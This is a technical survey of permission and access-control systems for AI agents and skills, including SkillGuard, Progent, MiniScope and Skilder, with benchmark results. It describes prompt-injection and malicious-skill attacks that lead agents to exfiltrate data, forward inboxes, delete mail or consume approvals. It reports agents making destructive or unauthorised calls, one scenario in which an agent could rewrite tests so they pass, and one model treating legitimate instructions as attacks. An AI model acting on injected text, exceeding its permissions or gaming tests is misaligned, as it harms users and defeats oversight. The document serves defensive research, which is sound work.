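Suppose a history skill declares Read and git, a web skill declares Read and web fetch, and the user has permission for all three tools. Each skill passes the check on its own. The table compares what happens when the agent loads both under SIGIL's rule and under a rule that simply adds their permissions together:

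| Tool | History skill | Web skill | Union of the two | Intersection, as in SIGIL |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Read | Declared | Declared | Runs | Runs |
| git | Declared | Not declared | Runs | Needs authorisation |
| Web fetch | Not declared | Declared | Runs | Needs authorisation |

Under the union, the agent can fetch a page and then push files to a server without asking anyone, a combination that neither skill declared. A prompt injection in the page could exploit this, and so could a hostile web skill whose own manifest looks modest. Under the intersection, the user has a chance to stop both the fetch and the push.

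Claude Code's documentation doesn't describe limiting the agent to the permissions that two skills share, so invoking both in the same turn would presumably give it every permission that either skill grants.

The host can't reliably limit each skill to its own tools, because both skills' instructions are in the same context and it can't reliably tell which skill led the model to request a particular call. Tymshare's compiler had the same problem with its two sources of authority. Allowing only the intersection, meaning the tools that every loaded skill has declared, avoids the need to tell the skills apart.

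### Is the intersection too strict?

People often load two skills to use them together. A user might ask the agent to look up a library's latest version online and commit the update, which takes both web fetch and git. The intersection of the two skills' pre-approved tools includes neither, so the agent would need authorisation for both. Each further skill can shrink the shared set but not enlarge it, and a skill that declares no tools, such as a writing style guide, would empty it. Users who load many skills could end up with prompts for almost everything.

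Shen and colleagues let the user authorise what the intersection excludes. The remaining protection depends on what the authorisation covers. Approving one exact commit gives the agent only that commit, but allowing git and web fetch for the rest of the task gives it the union again.

Dongol's proofs support approving an exact message rather than the next use of a tool. In one of the modelled agents, the user approves the next use of an email tool, whatever the message. An injected instruction can use up that approval first and send private data, and the monitor then blocks the user's own reply. If the user approves the exact message, only that message can go out, so an attacker can't choose what the agent sends. An attacker who sees when the message arrives may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

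Approving exact calls requires more prompts, which people may stop reading. A host could prompt less often by taking the order of events into account. Dongol proves that an agent with a fixed plan is relatively secure if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction makes a single call, at a moment that doesn't depend on the secrets, and it doesn't account for timing.

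Under such a rule, the agent could use git without approval until it fetched its first web page. The library update requires reading the web before committing, so the user would still have to approve the commit. Web fetches after the first page would also need approval, because a web address can carry data out.

SIGIL's loader calculates the shared permissions and puts them in the model's context, but SIGIL also needs something to enforce them. Shen and colleagues don't describe checking each later tool call against these permissions, and they present SIGIL as a complement to systems that do check calls. Without such a check, the permissions are only an instruction that the model may not follow.

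In the SIGIL paper's test with 33 malicious skills that relied on interactions between skills, SIGIL mitigated 90.2% of the attacks. The paper also mentions "one missed case", which doesn't match that percentage, so the exact figure is uncertain. The missed attack used only permissions that the skills shared and the user had authorised.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof that a monitor enforces its policy does not show that the policy is safe. In one AgentDojo run with the model gpt-oss-120b, an attack on Trident succeeded without any request to the user. The injected text asked the agent to visit a web page, which the administrator's policy allowed for any task in that setting. The monitor enforced the policy correctly, but the policy was too permissive.

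An attacker can also do harm without violating a sensible policy. In an example from *Trident*, the policy allows the agent to make one payment of up to $5,000 to a supplier on file. An attacker can't redirect the money to a new account. But the amount comes from an email, so a false invoice for $4,900 would pass every check if it appeared to come from one of those suppliers.

The definition of security used in a proof can also leave out behavior that matters. One of Dongol's agents sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an injected instruction makes it send the calendar in response to an email that isn't a meeting request, the agent still counts as secure, because the attacker could have learned the same thing by requesting a meeting. An agent that refuses every call also counts as secure. Dongol's proofs don't cover attacks that cause damage without revealing anything,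 such as deleting files.

Checks on tools and data do not establish that the work itself is sound. If a user approves an exact `git commit` command and the change contains a security flaw, the permission system has worked correctly, but someone still has to read the code to find the flaw.

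## Experiments on enforcing permissions while an agent runs

CaMeL's guarantee depends on a fixed plan, but most coding agents change their plans as they work. Several research groups have built permission systems for such agents and tested how many attacks get through and how much legitimate work the agents could still do. All the systems check tool calls as the agent makes them. They differ mainly in the source of the permissions, which can be a skill's author, a language model, a service's published documentation or an employer.

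### Permissions that a skill declares

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) requires each skill to come with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the skill may need. Each entry names a permission, such as `READ_FILE` or `POST_WEB` (sending data to a website), and sets whether matching calls run, need the user's confirmation or never run. An entry can also have constraints, such as allowing access only to files in the workspace. SkillGuard registers these permissions when the skill loads. Like a SIGIL manifest, the manifest must cover everything the skill does.

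SkillGuard runs as a hook, so it works with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI without changes to their code. These hosts name their tools differently, so SkillGuard translates each tool call into one of its own permissions before checking it. Pan and colleagues read 1,260 published skills to find out whether SkillGuard's categories cover what skills do. They found that 784 of the skills contained explicit instructions to act on a resource, such as a file or an outside service. All but one of the 1,408 resources they recorded fitted an existing category.

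The paper gives two accounts of what happens to calls that the skill didn't declare or that break a constraint. In its description of access control, the user decides whether to allow these calls, along with calls that need a permission classed as dangerous. In its description of enforcement, and in the tests, SkillGuard blocks undeclared calls and calls that break a constraint, without asking the user.

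Pan and colleagues illustrate the process with a skill for editing Word documents. In a malicious version of the skill, one step runs a script that sends the document to an outside server. When the agent requests the command that starts the script, SkillGuard goes through these steps:

1. The hook passes the command to SkillGuard before it runs.
2. SkillGuard translates the command into the permission for running shell commands. It looks for that permission in the workspace's defaults, the skill's manifest and the user's approvals from this session. If the permission is missing, SkillGuard blocks the command or asks the user, depending on which account applies.
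3. If the permission is there, SkillGuard checks its constraints, such as a list of forbidden command patterns.
4. If the permission needs confirmation, the user can allow the command once, allow it for the session or deny it. An approval for the session keeps the original constraints.
5. Because a shell command can do many different things, SkillGuard starts a small agent with read-only access. This agent reads the command and the script and lists the permissions they need. Here the list includes `POST_WEB`.
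6. SkillGuard checks the permissions on that list against the same policy. The manifest doesn't declare `POST_WEB`, so SkillGuard blocks the command and the script never starts.

Step 5 examines the script's contents, which Claude Code's permission rules don't do. But the list is only a prediction, and the agent that writes it may miss something that a sandbox would block.

The tests used 50 skills from Skill-Inject, a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with malicious versions. In "contextual" attacks the malicious instruction blends in with the skill's normal steps, and in "obvious" attacks it doesn't. The baseline was the same host without SkillGuard. The table gives each result without SkillGuard and then with it:

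| Host and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Average time per run |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 | 258 → 343 seconds |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 | 190 → 365 seconds |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 | 338 → 193 seconds |

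SkillGuard prevented a little under half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so it helps but is far from reliable. In Gemini CLI, more than half of the contextual attacks still worked. Claude Code was a weak test of SkillGuard because so few attacks succeeded there without it. Pan and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude Code refusing suspicious instructions or stopping to ask, and partly to the agent failing to finish complicated tasks, including those set by the attacker.

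All the lost tasks were in Codex, where manifests that left out a permission may have blocked legitimate steps. Codex also took almost twice as long, because it tended to make a new plan after each refusal. Claude Code tended to stop, so its runs became shorter. Token use rose by 24.7% on average.

Many of the attacks that got through used permissions the skill had declared for its normal work. For example, an email skill needs permission to send email, and that permission also allowed it to follow an instruction to forward the whole inbox to someone else. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting network permissions to particular sites. That would help when the attacker's site isn't on the permitted list, but it wouldn't distinguish a legitimate message from a malicious one sent through the same email service.

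Two of the researchers wrote the manifests based on the safe versions of the skills, so the tests represent an honest skill that someone later tampered with. A hostile author who also wrote the manifest could declare network access, and the user would then have to notice that a document editor shouldn't need it.

The tests also approved every declared request automatically, so they don't measure how many prompts a person would have to answer. Pan and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on protection, since real users might refuse suspicious requests. Users might also refuse legitimate requests, so the task results could be somewhat optimistic.

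### Rules that a model writes for each task

A manifest has to cover everything a skill might do for any user, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a new policy for each request. The policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is `alice`. Ordinary software, not a language model, then checks every call between the agent and its tools. It applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule matches.

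Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's latest to-do email says. The agent can't know which tools it will need until it has read the email, so the policy changes as it works:

| What the agent has just learned | Proposed change to the policy | How Progent treats the change |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email | Starting policy |
| The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Add reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
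| The user's Slack name is `alice` | Limit Slack messages to `alice` | Narrowing, applied automatically |
| A recent email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | Add sending email, if the instruction fools the model | Expansion, needs approval |

To classify a change, Progent compares the set of calls that the old policy P allows, written A(P), with the set that the new policy P′ allows. The change is a narrowing if

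A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, makes this comparison for every possible argument. It follows that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. The property holds even if an attacker controls the model that proposes the changes.

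However, the solver cannot distinguish good expansions from bad ones. Both expansions in the table came from text in an email, but the user wanted only one of them. Whoever approves expansions has to make that distinction.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both to run the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defence that chose tools by name, ignoring their arguments, blocked fewer attacks and more legitimate work.

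Those results came from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so the solver's verdicts had no effect on the outcome. The improvement came from the model writing good policies. The starting policy, with no later changes, cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion allowed slightly fewer attacks than approving every expansion. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the starting policy and each expansion, but the researchers assumed that this person had strong security awareness and would never allow payments to an unrestricted recipient.

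*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly argues that Progent's enforcement is deterministic, but that its value depends on the policy being correct and complete. It adds that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the model to loosen the policy.

Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so Shi and colleagues expect few prompts. Many AgentDojo requests state their goal clearly, which lets the model write most of the policy at the start. A request like "fix the failing tests" would probably lead to more expansions. *Progent* gives no figures for delay, but a model has to decide after each tool call whether to change the policy, which must take some time.

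### Permissions that a solver selects

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes its permissions from the services an agent uses, such as Gmail or Slack. These services already divide access into scopes under OAuth, a standard for letting an app use someone's account without knowing the password. Each scope permits certain methods, which are operations such as reading or deleting a message. MiniScope treats one scope as broader than another if it permits all the same methods and more.

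The agent submits a plan that lists the methods it intends to call. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

The variable x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 otherwise. For each planned method, the solver must select at least one scope that permits it. Each scope has a weight based on how many methods it permits. Suppose a plan needs two methods. One scope covers both but permits 15 methods in total, while two narrower scopes cover one each and permit four and three methods. The solver picks the two narrower scopes because their total weight is 7 rather than 15.

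If the agent lacks the scopes it needs, MiniScope prompts the user to allow them once, for the session or always. The user can also refuse. The agent never receives the user's real credentials. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and adds the credentials only if the call is within them. Otherwise, the call fails.

The solver finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan, but the plan may differ from what the user asked for. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a hostile email persuades the agent to add a deletion to its plan. MiniScope correctly determines that the plan now requires full access to Gmail, and the attack fails only if the user notices the unexpected request and refuses it. If the user had already granted full access, MiniScope would allow the deletion without prompting the user. Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the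 granted scopes from their guarantee.

"Smallest" also depends on how MiniScope measures size. If every method counts equally, a scope that permits one deletion is smaller than a scope that permits three kinds of reading. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that *MiniScope* doesn't discuss whether the best solution is unique. If two different sets tie, the calculation gives no reason to choose one over the other, even though a user might care a great deal which is chosen.

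Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Google Drive, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom. They compared it with an agent that had no permission checks, one that needed approval for each method, and one whose permissions a second language model selected. They supported their security claims with analysis and didn't run a benchmark of attacks.

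On requests that spanned several applications, GPT-5 selected scopes that permitted on average 12% more methods than MiniScope's, and Qwen3-30B selected scopes that permitted more than twice as many. The comparison favours MiniScope, because the researchers used its own solution as the standard. Still, it shows little reason to have a model do a calculation that ordinary software can do exactly.

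MiniScope was also much faster than having GPT-5 select the scopes. The same multi-application requests took an average of 4.91 seconds with no checks, 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 20.50 seconds with GPT-5. These times exclude how long a person takes to answer a prompt.

To estimate the number of prompts, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests. The simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of the requests, depending on how cautious each user was. One of them, a language model told to care about security, faced about a quarter as many prompts as it did under approval by method. Even 18% is a lot of requests to confirm for someone who uses an agent all day.

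Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to help audit real products, and found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that permitted 50 methods, although its features needed only 32. Its advertised features were read-only, but the scopes also allowed it to change and delete emails.

### Tools that run only after a skill loads

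Agents normally load skills in stages to save tokens. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to control access. Its system, Skilder, is an MCP server that sits between an agent and a company's tools and groups skills into roles, such as "Tier 1 Support" or "Billing Admin". At first the agent receives only a list of the roles its session may use. When it loads a role, it gets the role's instructions and can call the role's tools. The server refuses calls to any other tool.

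The company sets the list of available roles at the start of the session, and nothing in the conversation can add to it. The agent can load any role on the list when a task seems to need it. A prompt injection might cause the agent to load a role the user didn't need, so a company should keep each session's list short.

Stettler and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Skilder, tested a simulation of its access checks rather than the live product. They used invented customer data, 13 customer-service scenarios and six models. One baseline gave the model every tool from the start, and the other had a coordinating agent that passed work to specialist agents, each with its own tools.

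No forbidden call went through once a model had loaded a role and made a request. In one scenario, a user asked for ordinary support, then pressed the agent to delete some accounts. The agent made a destructive call in 23 of 60 trials with every tool available, but in none with Skilder, because the session's list didn't include the administrator role. The specialist agents did just as well when the researchers removed the administrator from the team. Restricting what the session could reach therefore seems to matter more than loading tools in stages.

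In another scenario, a customer demanded a $1,200 refund and the agent was supposed to pass the request to a person. Skilder's limit was $500. No refund exceeded it in 60 trials, but the agent tried to exceed it only once, so the scenario barely tested the check. In nine other trials, the agent refunded $500 even though the customer hadn't agreed to accept that amount instead. The server allowed those payments because they were within the limit.

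A third scenario tested enforcement more thoroughly, using a company policy that required the agent to offer two alternatives before paying a refund. When the policy was only guidance, the models paid too early in 9 of 30 trials with every tool available and in 5 of 30 with Skilder. A check on the order of the steps reduced early refunds to zero in both setups. In the Skilder setup, the check blocked an early refund in 12 trials, and the agent then completed a valid refund in eight of them.

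The difficulty was in getting some models to load the right role at all. The table shows how many of 40 trials each model passed on four ordinary support tasks that involved no attack:

| Model | All tools available from the start | Skilder |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40 | 37 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 31 | 19 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 39 | 22 |

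Qwen and Ministral often failed to complete the loading steps. In its three failed trials, Opus instead treated the role's legitimate instructions as a possible prompt injection and told the customer about the loading process. A model that treats unexpected instructions as suspect may treat a skill the same way, since both reach it as text in the middle of a task.

Loading roles takes extra steps, which use more tokens than they save when there are few tools. With 30 tools, Skilder used about as many tokens as the full tool list. With 225 tools, a single customer lookup took 9,084 tokens with Skilder and 51,330 with the full list.

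### Who writes the policy and who decides

All four systems can refuse a call without the agent's cooperation, but they rely on people and models at different points:

| System | Who writes the policy | What happens to an undeclared action | What a model does |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| SkillGuard | The skill's author, with defaults for the workspace | Blocked in the tests, though one part of the design sends it to the user | Lists the permissions a shell command needs |
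| Progent | A model, for each request, with optional fixed rules from people | Blocked, unless someone approves a wider policy | Writes and updates the policy |
| MiniScope | A solver, using the services' published scopes | Blocked, but the agent can ask the user for more scopes | Writes the plan that the solver works from |
| Skilder | The company | Blocked, but the agent can load another role on its list | Chooses which roles to load |

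SkillGuard is the only one of the four in which a model directly helps judge individual calls, and it does so only for shell commands. In the other three, software checks each call against existing permissions. The model affects the outcome earlier, and a mistake there can be just as serious. For example, if Progent's model writes a rule that allows payments to anyone, the software will enforce it.

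For a user worried about hostile skills, it matters most whether the skill's author can influence the policy. SkillGuard lets the author write the policy, while Skilder doesn't, provided the company reviews the skills in each role. Progent assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that attackers can't change the agent's own instructions. A stranger's skill doesn't fit these assumptions well, because the agent is supposed to follow the skill's instructions. Fixed rules set by the user or an organisation, such as Claude Code's deny rules, would still apply.

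### What tests with fixed attacks can show

A benchmark that repeats the same attacks with and without a defence gives a fair comparison for those attacks. A single successful attack also proves that the defence has a gap. A low attack success rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the model as well as the defence. If the model ignores a malicious instruction, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the *Trident* tests on AgentDojo, it never makes the call that the defence is meant to block.

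Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, avoid this problem by testing the defence directly. They take the tasks in AgentDojo, generate calls that a task doesn't need, and check whether the defence would allow them, even if no agent ever proposed them. They weight each unneeded call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or moves money:

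leakage = weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls tested

A defence that blocks everything has zero leakage, so Sharma and colleagues also measure the share of necessary calls that it allows.

In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a standing rent payment to 1,200, the amount in the landlord's notice. Progent allowed the correct change, but it would also have allowed the agent to set the rent to 0 or 0.01. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the correct amount and blocked both wrong ones. CaMeL blocked all three, including the change the user wanted. This is a single task, and the models differed from those in Progent's own tests, but it shows how a defence can stop 99% of a benchmark's attacks and still permit obvious mistakes that none of those attacks are designed to cause.

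Sharma and colleagues tested five defences. Across all 97 tasks, two of them had almost the same leakage but differed by 37 percentage points in the share of legitimate tasks they completed, so leakage can't be worked out from the usual scores. Leakage is also an imperfect measure, because AgentDojo's built-in checks confirmed only 27% of the labels that mark a call as needed or unneeded. The rest depend on Ajar's rules, which count a harmless check of the account balance as excess.

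A fixed set of attacks also can't adapt to the defence. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack designed with Progent in mind, and the success rate rose only slightly. That is encouraging, but a determined attacker could try many more, and even a low success rate adds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

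Some violations can be detected only by looking at several calls together. For example, a skill's instructions might require the agent to validate a file before using it. If the agent skips this step, each call it makes can still be acceptable on its own. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks each new call against the whole history of the run. On 152 recorded runs with known outcomes, it detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It clearly outperformed Progent and another system that checks calls one at a time. Like them, it can't detect what happens inside a script.

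*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure wrongly refused calls, the burden on users and delay, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria. The burden on users is probably the largest gap in these experiments. SkillGuard's tests and Progent's main tests approved requests automatically, MiniScope's used simulated users, and Skilder's didn't involve permission prompts. SkillGuard, Progent and MiniScope all rely on a person to refuse the wrong request, but none of the studies measured how often ordinary users would do so.

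## Experiments on choosing the right permissions

SkillGuard, MiniScope and similar systems block calls outside a set of permissions, so they protect the user only if the set is right. A set can leave out access that the task needs or grant access that it doesn't. Several research groups have tested whether language models can avoid both errors, and one has tried to teach models to do this using the text of skills.

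### Precision and recall of a permission set

Precision measures how much of the granted access the task needs, and recall measures how much of the needed access the policy grants:

precision = needed permissions granted ÷ all permissions granted

recall = needed permissions granted ÷ all permissions needed

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The task needs four permissions, and the policy grants five:

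| Permission | Needed | Granted |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Read `auth.ts` | Yes | Yes |
| Edit `auth.ts` | Yes | Yes |
| Read the test file | Yes | Yes |
| Run `npm test` | Yes | No |
| Edit the test file | No | Yes |
| Read `.env` | No | Yes |

Three of the five granted permissions are needed, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. Three of the four needed permissions are granted, so recall is 3/4, or 75%. The agent can't run the tests, so it can't check its fix. It could also rewrite the tests so that they pass later, and it can read a file that may hold passwords.

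A policy that grants everything has perfect recall and very low precision, so neither number means much without the other. Both also count every permission equally. An unneeded permission to read `.env` lowers precision no more than an unneeded permission to read a harmless file, which is why Sharma and colleagues weighted unneeded calls by the harm they could do. Similarly, a task can still fail completely under a policy with 75% recall.

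### Models that write a policy for a task

In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether frontier models can work out the right permissions before a task starts. Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic terminal tasks. The model receives the instruction and the terminal environment, then writes a policy specifying which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the reference permissions, and programs check whether the task succeeds and whether an attack succeeds.

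The models often left out permissions that the task required and granted access that was sensitive or never used. A more generous setting would not fix this, because the models were wrong about which files mattered. Some of the missing permissions were for files needed further along the chain of commands. For example, `npm test` might start a test runner that reads its own configuration file, and a policy that covers only the code and its tests would block that read.

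More reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem. Each model made its own kind of error more consistently, either granting too many permissions or writing policies so strict that tasks failed. Yan and colleagues think the difficulty comes from asking for the whole policy at once, because the model has to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in the same answer.

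They therefore split the work into two stages. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything it might need. It then checks whether the task supports each entry and how sensitive that entry is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced the number of successful attacks for every model tested. Improving both is encouraging, because loosening a policy would normally help attackers too.

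Tight limits can lower success rates and raise costs even when the task remains possible. *Permission Denied* (2026) takes an existing coding benchmark and adds restrictions on network access, files and system privileges, which the operating system enforces. The researchers checked that the tasks were still solvable under the strictest policy, so that impossible tasks would not count as the models' failures. Under that policy, success fell by as much as 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by as much as 167.3%. Agents tended to keep working until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, rather than stopping early. A user who omits a permission may therefore pay for a long failed run before discovering the omission.

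### Models that grant access to other agents

A main agent that delegates work has to decide what each subagent may use. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in this role. The benchmark has 41 scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering, with 258 rounds of work. The main agent can read only text and can reach only part of the workspace directly, so it has to delegate. For each subagent, it chooses a model, a set of tools, and the files and folders the subagent may open. Every main agent has the same subagents, so differences in the results come from how well each main agent manages them.

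Xiong and colleagues calculate precision from what happened in the run. Tool precision is the share of granted tools that a subagent used, and file precision is the share of granted files that it opened. Some of the results:

| Main agent | Rounds passed | Tool precision | File precision |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 69.8% | 45.7% |
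| GLM-5.2 | 66.3% | 67.4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 79.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 73.9% | 46.3% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 34.5% | 22.4% | 11.7% |

No model reached 50% file precision, so the subagents typically received at least twice as many files as they opened. In the cases that Xiong and colleagues examined, the extra access didn't help the subagents produce correct work. The models did much better with the clear-cut rule against giving editing tools to a subagent that only needed to read. All except GLM-4.7 Flash followed it at least 92% of the time. Choosing particular files is harder, partly because the main agent may have to decide before anyone has read them.

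These figures measure use rather than need. If a subagent opens ten irrelevant files, its file precision goes up. The benchmark also has no direct measure of recall. A missing permission shows up only through a failed round or an attempt to open something outside the grant. Subagents under DeepSeek V4 Pro made an average of 5.78 such attempts each, compared with 0.48 under GPT-5.5, although the two models had almost the same file precision. The count doesn't show whether DeepSeek left out files that its subagents needed or the subagents tried to open files they didn't need.

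Each model completed the benchmark only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the low file precision across all twelve models.

### Learning permissions from the text of skills

Training a model to grant access more precisely requires examples of good grants, and ordinary records of successful work don't provide them. They show which files an agent opened but not which it needed. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) takes the missing information from skills, whose instructions often describe each step of a job along with its tools and files. The method has four stages:

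1. A model, GLM-5.2, reads a skill and invents a realistic task that requires it. It creates the input files and writes a procedure of 5 to 12 steps. For each step that a subagent should carry out, the procedure lists the smallest set of files and tools needed.
2. An agent carries out the task with the procedure in front of it. In some tasks, certain files are off limits to the main agent, so it has to grant a subagent access to them.
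3. GLM-5.2 judges the run in a separate session without seeing the procedure. It checks that the result is correct, that the agent respected the off-limits files, that the run looks natural and that the agent actually ran the skill's code.
4. The researchers remove the procedure from the runs that pass and train smaller models to imitate them.

Of 4,413 runs, 2,871 passed. The most common reason for rejection was an incorrect or incomplete result. In 129 runs the agent violated the limits on protected files, for example by reading a restricted configuration file directly instead of delegating the step.

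After training, the model receives only the task and chooses the permissions itself. It has learned from many skills what kinds of access different tasks require, but when a user loads a skill, it doesn't convert that skill's text into a permission list.

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3.5, an open model, and tested them on ClawArena-Team. For comparison, they trained the same models on equal amounts of data from two earlier projects, Chain-of-Agents, which covers collaboration between agents, and ToolMind, which covers tool use. They also repeated their own method with parts left out. These are the results for the larger version, which has 35 billion parameters:

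| Training | Rounds passed | Tool precision | File precision |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None beyond the original model | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% |
| Full method | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| Chain-of-Agents data | 48.1% | 55.2% | 22.4% |
| ToolMind data | 46.5% | 42.3% | 24.1% |
| Full method, no written procedure | 53.5% | 63.6% | 38.3% |
| Full method, no filtering of runs | 49.2% | 57.7% | 30.5% |
| Full method, grants removed from the examples | 40.7% | 50.9% | 27.0% |

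The full method improved both kinds of precision and helped the model pass more rounds. With it, the model's file precision was higher than that of all twelve models Xiong and colleagues tested, including Claude Fable 5, though Fable 5 passed far more rounds. The smaller Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, improved its file precision from 21.7% to 43.9%.

In one scenario, the main agent had to decide whether satellite images supported a claimed boundary change. The original model gave an image analyst the whole `imagery` folder and three tools. The trained model gave the analyst two images, one data file and the reading tool. It passed all five rounds, while the original passed four.

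Training didn't damage the model's general abilities. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, its pass rate rose from 28.1% to 34.8%, although data designed for terminal work raised it further, to 38.2%.

In the version without a written procedure, the agent still had the skill's own text, but file precision rose only from 35.4% to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came when GLM-5.2 first turned the skill into explicit steps with a minimal grant for each. The resulting permissions therefore depend heavily on how GLM-5.2 wrote those steps and grants, which no person checked. The judge's four criteria don't include whether a grant was larger than necessary. In a sample of 100 runs, verdicts from a second model, GPT-6 Sol, matched 91% of the judge's, but both models could make the same mistake.

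Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the test. The published example of a training run creates subagents with the same kind of command as ClawArena-Team, including the same fields for models, tools and paths. The data from Chain-of-Agents and ToolMind wasn't built around such grants. Testing in a host that delegates differently would show how much of the improvement carries over.

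### When the skill's author is careless or hostile

Permissions taken from a skill's text can be too narrow or too broad, even though an honest author who has done the job many times is a good source on what it requires. The text includes only what the author thought of while writing. A careless author may leave out a configuration file that was always present on their own machine, or tell the agent to search a whole folder when one file would do.

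The reasoning behind the method fails when a skill's author is hostile. If the instructions for a document editor include a step that reads the user's cloud keys, a procedure based on those instructions will list the keys as necessary. Even the smallest grant that lets that step run gives too much access. *From Procedures to Permissions* doesn't report any tests with malicious skills.

A bad skill's author could do less harm if the skill's text were used in training than if it were used when the skill loads. In training, the skill is mixed in with thousands of examples, and its author can't predict which tasks the finished model will work on. A host that calculated permissions from each skill as it loaded would let the author directly influence the result, much as SkillGuard's manifests do.

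The user's request is a safer starting point for choosing permissions. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a defence in which a separate model writes a policy from the original request and the list of available tools. Each tool gets one rule, which sets how widely the agent may use it and whether it may do so immediately, only after approval or never. In one version, agents pass the policy on with the work, and each handover can narrow it but not widen it. A skill's instructions aren't an input to the policy, so they can't add anything to it.

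But requests are often vague, and the model that interprets them could make the errors that AuthBench found. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also warns that a manipulated prompt can contain a request for more access than the user intended. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) calculates permissions from the text of the task, the agent's role and the organisation's policy when someone assigns the work. The agent never receives credentials outside that set, so it cannot be persuaded to misuse them.

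A host could also treat the skill's text as a proposal and grant only the proposed permissions that the request and the organisation's rules support. The author's knowledge could then help narrow the permissions but not widen them. The weakness is that someone would still have to approve any legitimate need that only the skill's author knows about.

### Human review and observed runs

Human reviewers and test runs are good at catching different mistakes. A reviewer can see that a document editor should not read cloud keys, even if the skill's instructions describe this as a routine step. But the reviewer could easily miss that a test runner needs a particular configuration file, which a test run would reveal at once.

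A plain log of a run has the weakness already seen in ClawArena-Team, because it records the permissions an agent used rather than those it needed. If a malicious script reads the cloud keys, that access looks like part of the job in the log. *Aletheia* (2026) tests more directly whether a permission is needed. It examines rules written for coding agents and runs each task twice, first with all the permissions a rule requests and then with one removed. Both runs use the same starting project, model settings and budget, and the instruction that asks for the permission stays in place, so only the access changes. If the agent is refused access but finds another way and still produces correct work, the permission was unnecessary for that task.

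This approach should expose many malicious requests, since a document editor can do its job without the user's keys. But a hostile author could write a script to fail without them, so a person still has to judge whether the skill should need them. The method also takes many runs, eleven for a single task with ten permissions, and another task may need a permission that the first did not.

Removing one permission at a time can also mislead when two permissions are interchangeable. Suppose an agent can change a file with either the editing tool or the shell. It still succeeds after losing either one, so both look unnecessary, but it fails after losing both.

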